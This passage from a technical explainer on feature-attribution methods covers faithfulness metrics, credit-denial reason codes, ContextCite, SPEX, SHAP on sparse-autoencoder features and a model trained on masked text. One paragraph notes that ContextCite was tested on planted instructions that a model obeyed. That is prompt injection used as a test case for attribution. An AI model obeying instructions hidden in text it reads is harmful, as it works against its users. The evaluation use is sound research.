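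| Attributions | Top two features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The first explanation lists the four single-feature effects exactly, so its infidelity is zero when the test removes one feature at a time. But features 1 and 2 alone produce an output of only 1, so they are far from sufficient. Features 2 and 3 produce 7, the best of the three pairs. Removing features 3 and 4 leaves features 1 and 2, so the output falls to 1, the largest drop.

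Nothing here is noisy or badly estimated, and the model is not especially strange, since adding a feature never lowers its output. The worked model is too small to show the conflict between sufficiency and comprehensiveness. When one of two features is selected, removing it is the same as keeping only the other, so the two metrics always agree.

### Eight metrics as three choices

Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight metrics in a common form. Each compares the input with certain altered inputs, defines which model response counts in the explanation's favour, and combines the results into one score. AOPC, the only one of the eight not described above, is the average drop in output as more top-ranked features are removed.

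| Metric | Altered inputs | Favourable response | Combined by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | random changes to the features | output changes by the predicted amount | average |
| Faithfulness correlation | random sets of features replaced | change tracks the sum of the attributions | correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | selected features removed | output falls | one comparison |
| AOPC | top features removed in growing numbers | output falls | average |
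| PGI | noise on the top features | output moves in either direction | average |
| Sufficiency | only the selected features kept | output stays high | one comparison |
| Insertion | top features restored in growing numbers | output is high | average |
| PGU | noise on the remaining features | output hardly moves | average |

The table helps explain why two metrics conflict. Comprehensiveness and AOPC both score an explanation higher when removing its top features lowers the output, and they differ only in how many features they remove. Comprehensiveness and PGI also differ in the response they measure. If altering a top feature raises the output, the explanation's PGI score rises but its comprehensiveness score falls.

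### Is one metric right and the rest poor measurements?

If faithfulness metrics all measured the same quantity, a disagreement between them would mean that at least one was wrong. Better sampling and more careful implementation would then bring their scores together, and the reliability tests would be the right way to choose among them.

Shanklin and colleagues think metrics disagree mostly because people can read a list of attributions in several ways, and each reading needs its own test. Even naming the top two features can mean that they are enough for the prediction or that they are necessary for it. On this view, faithfulness isn't fully defined until we specify how the explanation will be used.

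The four-feature example supports them strongly, since more precise measurement would not change any of the nine scores. But the claim that the eight metrics share one standard of accuracy depends partly on how the framework is defined, because it includes only metrics that judge an explanation by the model's outputs on the original and altered inputs. It excludes retraining tests such as ROAR, and someone who thinks a faithful explanation must match the model's internal computation would reject the shared standard.

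Some disagreement is also ordinary measurement error. If a removal test ranks random numbers above a real method, the result makes no sense however the attributions are interpreted. Dummy attributions and repeated runs can rule out a metric for a particular model and dataset. Among the remaining metrics, the one to believe is the one that tests the reader's intended use of the explanation.

### Which reasons should a credit denial list?

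US credit-denial notices are a good test of this idea because the law partly defines the explanation's purpose. Under the official interpretation of Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the stated reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason for the denial, but it need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and it may choose its own method of selecting reasons.

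In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated that lenders who use complex algorithms must still give accurate reasons, but it withdrew that guidance in 2025. A final rule in 2026 removed Regulation B's effects test, which concerns practices that disproportionately harm a protected group, but kept the duty to send notices. Shanklin and colleagues, who consulted the rules in June 2026, report that these changes did not affect the statute or the official interpretation they rely on.

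The Wells Fargo researchers' procedure compares a refused applicant with an approved reference profile. It uses Shapley values to divide the gap in their log odds of default among groups of features, then names the groups with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues examine two choices in this procedure, which reference profile to use and how to divide interactions.

The main reason for an applicant's risk score can depend on the reference it is compared with. Suppose an applicant scores 1 point worse on debt and 2 points worse on credit history than people who barely qualified. Compared with a much stronger applicant, the gaps might be 4 points on debt and 3 on credit history. The main reason is credit history in the first comparison and debt in the second.

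Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the approval threshold, because the notice should show applicants where they fell short of qualifying. The procedure allows this, although the bank researchers' illustration uses a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of every predictor. The rules permit a reference near the threshold but do not require one, since one of the two example methods in the official interpretation uses such a reference and the other uses the average of all applicants.

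The law is less helpful for interactions. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high use of available credit add 4 to the log odds of default, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, regardless of what else is in the credit file.

| Factor | Shapley share | Effect of correcting this factor alone |
|---|---|---|
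| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High use of available credit | 2 | 4 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would list missed payments and inquiries. If the file had the wrong figure for credit use, the applicant would have no reason to check it, even though correcting it would help more than correcting either listed factor. This counts against the Shapley ranking, since Congress also wanted the notices to help people find errors and improve their applications.

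Ranking by the effect of correcting one factor also has a problem. If either of the first two factors were enough on its own to add the 4 points, correcting just one would change nothing, so both would score zero. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that neither rule follows from the law. A lender that uses Shapley shares still has to explain why the largest shares are the principal reasons.

### What to report with an attribution

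A reader can't judge whether a metric suits the purpose unless the report states what was computed. Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten items:

1. The model and the exact output explained, such as a probability or a log odds
2. What counts as a feature, and any changes made for display
3. The reference values or background data
4. How the method represents an absent feature, or which altered inputs it uses
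5. The path or sampling scheme
6. Which axioms the method satisfies
7. The number of samples, random seeds and estimation error
8. The result of a randomisation check
9. At least one faithfulness metric and one stability metric
10. Known failure modes that apply

They illustrate this with a made-up report on a credit-risk model with 14 features, explained by TreeSHAP with 1,000 background rows. The report lists an infidelity of 0.012 under random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and includes a warning that income and the debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71.

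The warning is useful, but the infidelity score is hard to interpret. The model is an ensemble of trees, whose output is flat between jumps, so a little noise may hardly change it. If so, attributing zero to every feature could score just as well. Reporting the score of a dummy explanation next to the real one would show whether 0.012 is good.

The checklist also has no separate item for how well a surrogate fits, which matters for LIME, and it doesn't ask why the authors chose their metric. Shanklin and colleagues want that justification reported too. Without it, a developer could try several metrics and publish the most flattering one. For LIME on the worked model, a short report could look like this:

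| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Output explained | x1·x2 at (2, 3), which is 6 |
| Reference values | (1, 1) |
| Neighbourhood | all four presence vectors, Euclidean distance, kernel width 1 |
| Attributions | 2.46 for x1, 3.46 for x2 |
| Fit | weighted R² of 0.96; largest error 1.07, with both features removed |
| Metric | comprehensiveness for the top feature, same reference values: 4, against 3 for the opposite ranking |
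| Reason for the metric | the reader wants to know which single feature, if set to its reference, would lower the output most |
| Known problem | an interaction worth 2, of which each feature gets about 1.46 |

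## Do these methods hold up on language models?

LIME and SHAP can explain a language model's answer, but every step of the calculation gets harder. A feature may be a word, a sentence, a retrieved document or a direction inside the network. The output is a sequence of words, so researchers usually fix the original answer and measure how probable it remains after they remove part of the input. This leaves gaps or placeholder tokens that may never have appeared in the model's training data. Words also interact strongly. In "Her acting never fails to impress", "never" and "fails" each sound negative, but together they express praise. Every altered input also requires another run of a large model.

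### A linear surrogate over sentences

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) adapted LIME to find which sentences of a supplied text led a model to its answer. The method deletes a random set of sentences, about half on average, and computes the probability of the original answer. It does this 32 to 256 times, then fits a Lasso regression whose coefficients are the attributions. All subsets of sentences are equally likely to be sampled, and no kernel gives extra weight to texts close to the original.

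ContextCite's regression predicts the log odds of the answer, log(p/(1 − p)), instead of its probability p. This choice affects how much interaction there is to explain. The logarithms of the worked model's outputs, 6, 2, 3 and 1, are 1.79, 0.69, 1.10 and 0, and on this scale the two separate effects add up exactly to the combined effect. When p is small, the log odds are close to log p, so two sentences that each multiply the answer's probability by a fixed factor interact on the probability scale but hardly at all on the log-odds scale.

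In one example, ContextCite used 32 runs to explain an answer about the weather in Antarctica, although the text had 98 sentences. Ordinary regression cannot determine 98 coefficients from 32 outputs, but lasso can if only a few sentences matter. Here, two sentences accounted for most of the change. The assumption that few sentences matter holds less well in long conversations. *Tokengeist* (2026) applied ContextCite to conversations with a median of 77 sentences, using 64 removals, and got only a few non-zero weights. It suggests that this sparsity is why ContextCite recovered earlier parts of a conversation poorly.

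Cohen-Wang and colleagues checked the fit on new random removals by adding up the attributions of the remaining sentences and computing the rank correlation between these sums and the answer's actual probabilities. On question answering and summarisation, ContextCite with 32 runs matched or beat attention weights, gradients and removing one sentence at a time. But a rank correlation is a lenient test of additivity. In the worked model, the equal-weight surrogate misses every output by 0.5 but keeps the outputs in the right order, so its rank correlation is 1 despite the interaction.

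Planted instructions can test an attribution method because when an attacker hides a command in the text and the model obeys it, the command is known to have caused the response. ContextCite ranked the command first in more than 95% of cases. This is useful for security, but a single sentence that determines the whole response is about the easiest cause to find.

A low score is harder to interpret. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) points out that a passage can support an answer and still score low because the model learned the same fact in training. The score is correct as a measure of what removing the passage would change, but it misleads a reader who takes it to mean that the passage is irrelevant.

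### How much of the output is additive?

A stricter measure than rank correlation is R² on new removals. To see how interactions lower it, we can write the worked model's four outputs as

output = 3 ± 1 ± 1.5 ± 0.5

The term of size 1 is positive when x1 is present and negative when it is absent, and the term of size 1.5 follows the same rule for x2. The term of size 0.5 is the interaction, which is positive when both features are present or both are absent, and negative otherwise. If all four cases are equally likely, each term contributes its square to the variance, so the single-feature terms account for (1 + 2.25)/3.5, or 93%, of the variance. This is the R² of 0.93 that the equal-weight surrogate reached, and the other 7% is interaction.

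In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) wrote a language model's output in the same form, with a possible term for every set of words, and searched for the few large terms. They compared the result with LIME and KernelSHAP on 10,000 random removals per input. They used a small sentiment classifier for film reviews and a Llama model with 3 billion parameters for two other tasks, DROP, which requires reasoning over paragraphs, and HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several articles.

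| Task and input length | SPEX | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Film reviews, 256–511 words | 0.76 | 0.62 | −6.77 |
| Film reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.29 | −0.07 |
| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | 0.46 | −0.23 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.87 | 0.38 | −1.09 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | −0.31 |

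An unweighted linear fit came within 0.02 of LIME in every row. Sampling error can explain little of the shortfall, because the methods had tens of thousands of training removals from which to estimate at most about 2,000 coefficients. On the short HotpotQA texts, interactions therefore account for roughly 60% of the variation, and an additive explanation is not enough to predict what the model does.

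SHAP's negative scores mean that the sums of its attributions predict the output worse than a constant set to the average output. Shapley values are not meant to predict the output for partial inputs, so these scores do not indicate an error in the calculation. The score of −17.31 probably also includes a lot of sampling error.

These results are compatible with Cohen-Wang and colleagues' finding that linear surrogates are "often quite faithful". For a least-squares fit, an R² of 0.38 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.62, which may be enough to pick out the main sentences. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) also defends linear surrogates, but it relies on the same lenient rank correlation. All the R² figures describe texts with about half their words or sentences missing. The model may behave more or less additively when only one sentence is missing.

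### Finding the interactions

A text of 100 words has 4,950 pairs and over 160,000 triples, so testing each one is impractical. SPEX instead designs its removals so that the possible terms fall into a few hundred groups, most of which contain at most one large term. Shifting the pattern of removals flips the sign of that term in a sequence that identifies its words, and an error-correcting code reads the sequence despite noise from the smaller terms. This works only if few terms are large. It also took between 16,128 and 43,008 runs per input at the setting behind the table. (For an input of 11 words, running all 2,048 subsets would be cheaper.)

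Kang and colleagues illustrate what the extra terms can reveal with a changed trolley problem, in which the trolley is heading away from the five people and a added remark says the reader hasn't stretched before pulling the lever. The correct answer is not to pull the lever, which the Llama model gave in only 11.8% of trials. SPEX assigned negative effects to many words in the remark about stretching, while SHAP assigned its most negative values to words such as "pulling" and "lever". Deleting the remark raised accuracy to 20.8%, even though the remark is a further reason not to pull.

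*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of runs about tenfold by fitting boosted decision trees to the model's outputs and extracting the interactions from the trees. For an input of 100 units, its experiments would use about 1,300 to 5,300 runs. Across four datasets, the fit was roughly 15% to 25% better than Lasso's and kept improving with more runs after Lasso's had levelled off.

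The trees work well because large interactions tend to be nested. When Butler and colleagues dropped one word from a large term, the smaller set was also among the largest terms more than 80% of the time. The trees did badly on artificial functions made only of five-way terms. Part of the nesting comes from the way they write the output. If a model returns 6 when two features are present and 0 otherwise, the formula is 1.5 ± 1.5 ± 1.5 ± 1.5, with signs that depend on which features are present. Even a rule that requires both features therefore has single-feature terms as large as its interaction term.

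These explanations are also long. About 200 terms were enough to preserve the fit, a manageable number for a program predicting the effects of removals but too many for most readers.

Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, kept the trees but extracted exact interaction values from them faster. Their method, ProxySHAP, had lower error than ProxySPEX across 54 datasets, which include text. It can also estimate the trees' error and correct for it. This correction improves estimates for single features but can make them worse for larger interactions, because its variance can grow with n^(k−1) for n features and interactions of up to k of them. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 features. The reported error measures how accurately a method estimates a chosen interaction index, so it doesn't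 show which index a reader needs.

Modelling interactions isn't always worth the computation. Butler and colleagues also treated the attention heads of a Llama model as features and removed the least important ones. Models pruned with ProxySPEX kept higher accuracy than models pruned with Lasso. But *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) searched for the five heads that matter most for arithmetic problems, and a method without interactions did about as well with 300 runs as ProxySPEX did with 500. The comparison put ProxySPEX at a disadvantage, since its own experiments had used 5,000 runs. Still, finding a few important parts is easier than predicting the effect of every combination.

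For the effect of removing each word alone, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, prove how many runs are necessary. The direct method takes one run per word. Theirs estimates all the effects to within an error proportional to ε with a number of runs proportional to

√log(1/ε) / ε

This number doesn't depend on the length of the text, and provably no method with the same kind of access can do better by more than a constant factor. At ε = 0.01, the number is about 215 times an unknown constant. The guarantee assumes that the output changes smoothly as the attention to each word is gradually reduced, which matched measurements on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. The method also needs gradients, so it can't explain a model that is available only through its outputs. Even exact results can assign zero to each of two passages that state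 the same fact.

### SHAP on a network's internal features

Once a sparse autoencoder has split a network's activity into features, researchers can steer the network by changing the strength of one feature as the network runs. They can then compare the effect of that change directly with an attribution.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, the October 2026 study mentioned earlier, made this comparison on GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, using sentences from film reviews. The researchers trained a probe, a classifier that predicts a review's sentiment from the model's internal features, and used SHAP to explain the probe. They then steered 116 features one at a time and measured how much this changed GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. The table gives rank correlations.

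| Probe | Score for each feature | Correlation with size of effect | Correlation with signed effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP, averaged over reviews | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| Linear | probe's own weights | 0.096 | 0.410 |
| Small neural network | SHAP, averaged over reviews | 0.279 | −0.157 |

SHAP's magnitudes were moderately informative, but its signs did not predict the direction of the effect, while the probe's plain weights did. The three largest correlations in the table survived correction for multiple tests, but none did when the researchers repeated the analysis on ten random draws of 20 features.

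For the linear probe, the failure of the signs follows almost entirely from the averaging. A feature's average SHAP value is

weight × (mean activation in the explained reviews − mean activation in the background reviews)

Both sets of reviews are random samples from the same dataset, so the difference between their means is mostly sampling noise. With a weight of 2, a mean of 0.51 for the explained reviews and a background mean of 0.49, the averaged SHAP value is +0.04. Another background sample with a mean of 0.53 would make it −0.04, with no change to the probe or GPT-2. The weight is the natural predictor of the effect of steering upwards, because it is a slope and steering measures something close to one. The result is a good reason not to average signed SHAP values over a dataset. It is weak evidence about SHAP values for single sentences, whose correlation with the signed effect of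 switching off active features was 0.144, against −0.311 for the averaged values.

The researchers also edited sentences so that they knew the cause of the change. When they appended a short clause with a sentiment word, SHAP separated the affected features from randomly chosen ones with a score of 0.792, where 0.5 is chance. When they deleted a sentence's only sentiment word, the score was 0.520. They conclude that attribution detects the presence of an influence better than its absence. Position may also contribute to the difference, because they read the features at the last token. The appended word was always next to that token, while a deleted word could be anywhere in the sentence.

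Steering gives attributions a ground truth for only one question, which is how a particular output changes when a particular feature is changed by a set amount at a set position. Other interventions give other answers. When the researchers steered at every token instead of only the last, the neural probe's correlation fell from 0.279 to 0.210 and was no longer significant. Steering can also push the network into states that no real text produces, just as removal tests can create unrealistic inputs. In this study, SHAP explained the probe while steering acted on GPT-2, so a faithful explanation of the probe could fail the test if the probe relies on information that GPT-2 doesn't use to choose the next word.

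### Training a model to expect missing text

If removing words is unreliable because the model has never seen gaps, one remedy is to train it on gaps. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues proposed this in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (August 2026) and built Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. During training, a special token replaces a random share of the words, from none to all, and the model learns to restore them. The same token serves as the reference value, and a word's attribution is the drop in the output's score when the token replaces the word.

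Steerling-8B's developers require a faithful attribution to have validity and agreement. Validity means that the model's training covered the altered inputs. They say the usual reference values for SHAP, zero vectors and arbitrary masks, do not meet this requirement. Agreement means that the attribution predicts the effect of an intervention to within a stated tolerance. They credit earlier work with achieving validity by finetuning and extend the idea to all of training. Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average of comparable open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computation, so this approach seems to reduce ability only modestly.

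This is the most direct answer so far to the problem of unrealistic inputs, but only people who train the model can use it. It may also prepare the model for some removals better than others. If training masks each word independently, it will rarely hide one whole passage and leave everything around it intact, which is the removal that matters when checking a source.

Training on text with gaps also settles the dispute over dependent features, perhaps unintentionally. A model that learns to predict well from partial text learns to average over what the missing words might have been, given the words it can see. Its attributions are then close to conditional ones, so a word that is obvious from the rest of the sentence gets little credit.

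Familiar gaps don't make effects additive either. The worked model would keep its interaction even if it had seen both reference values throughout training.
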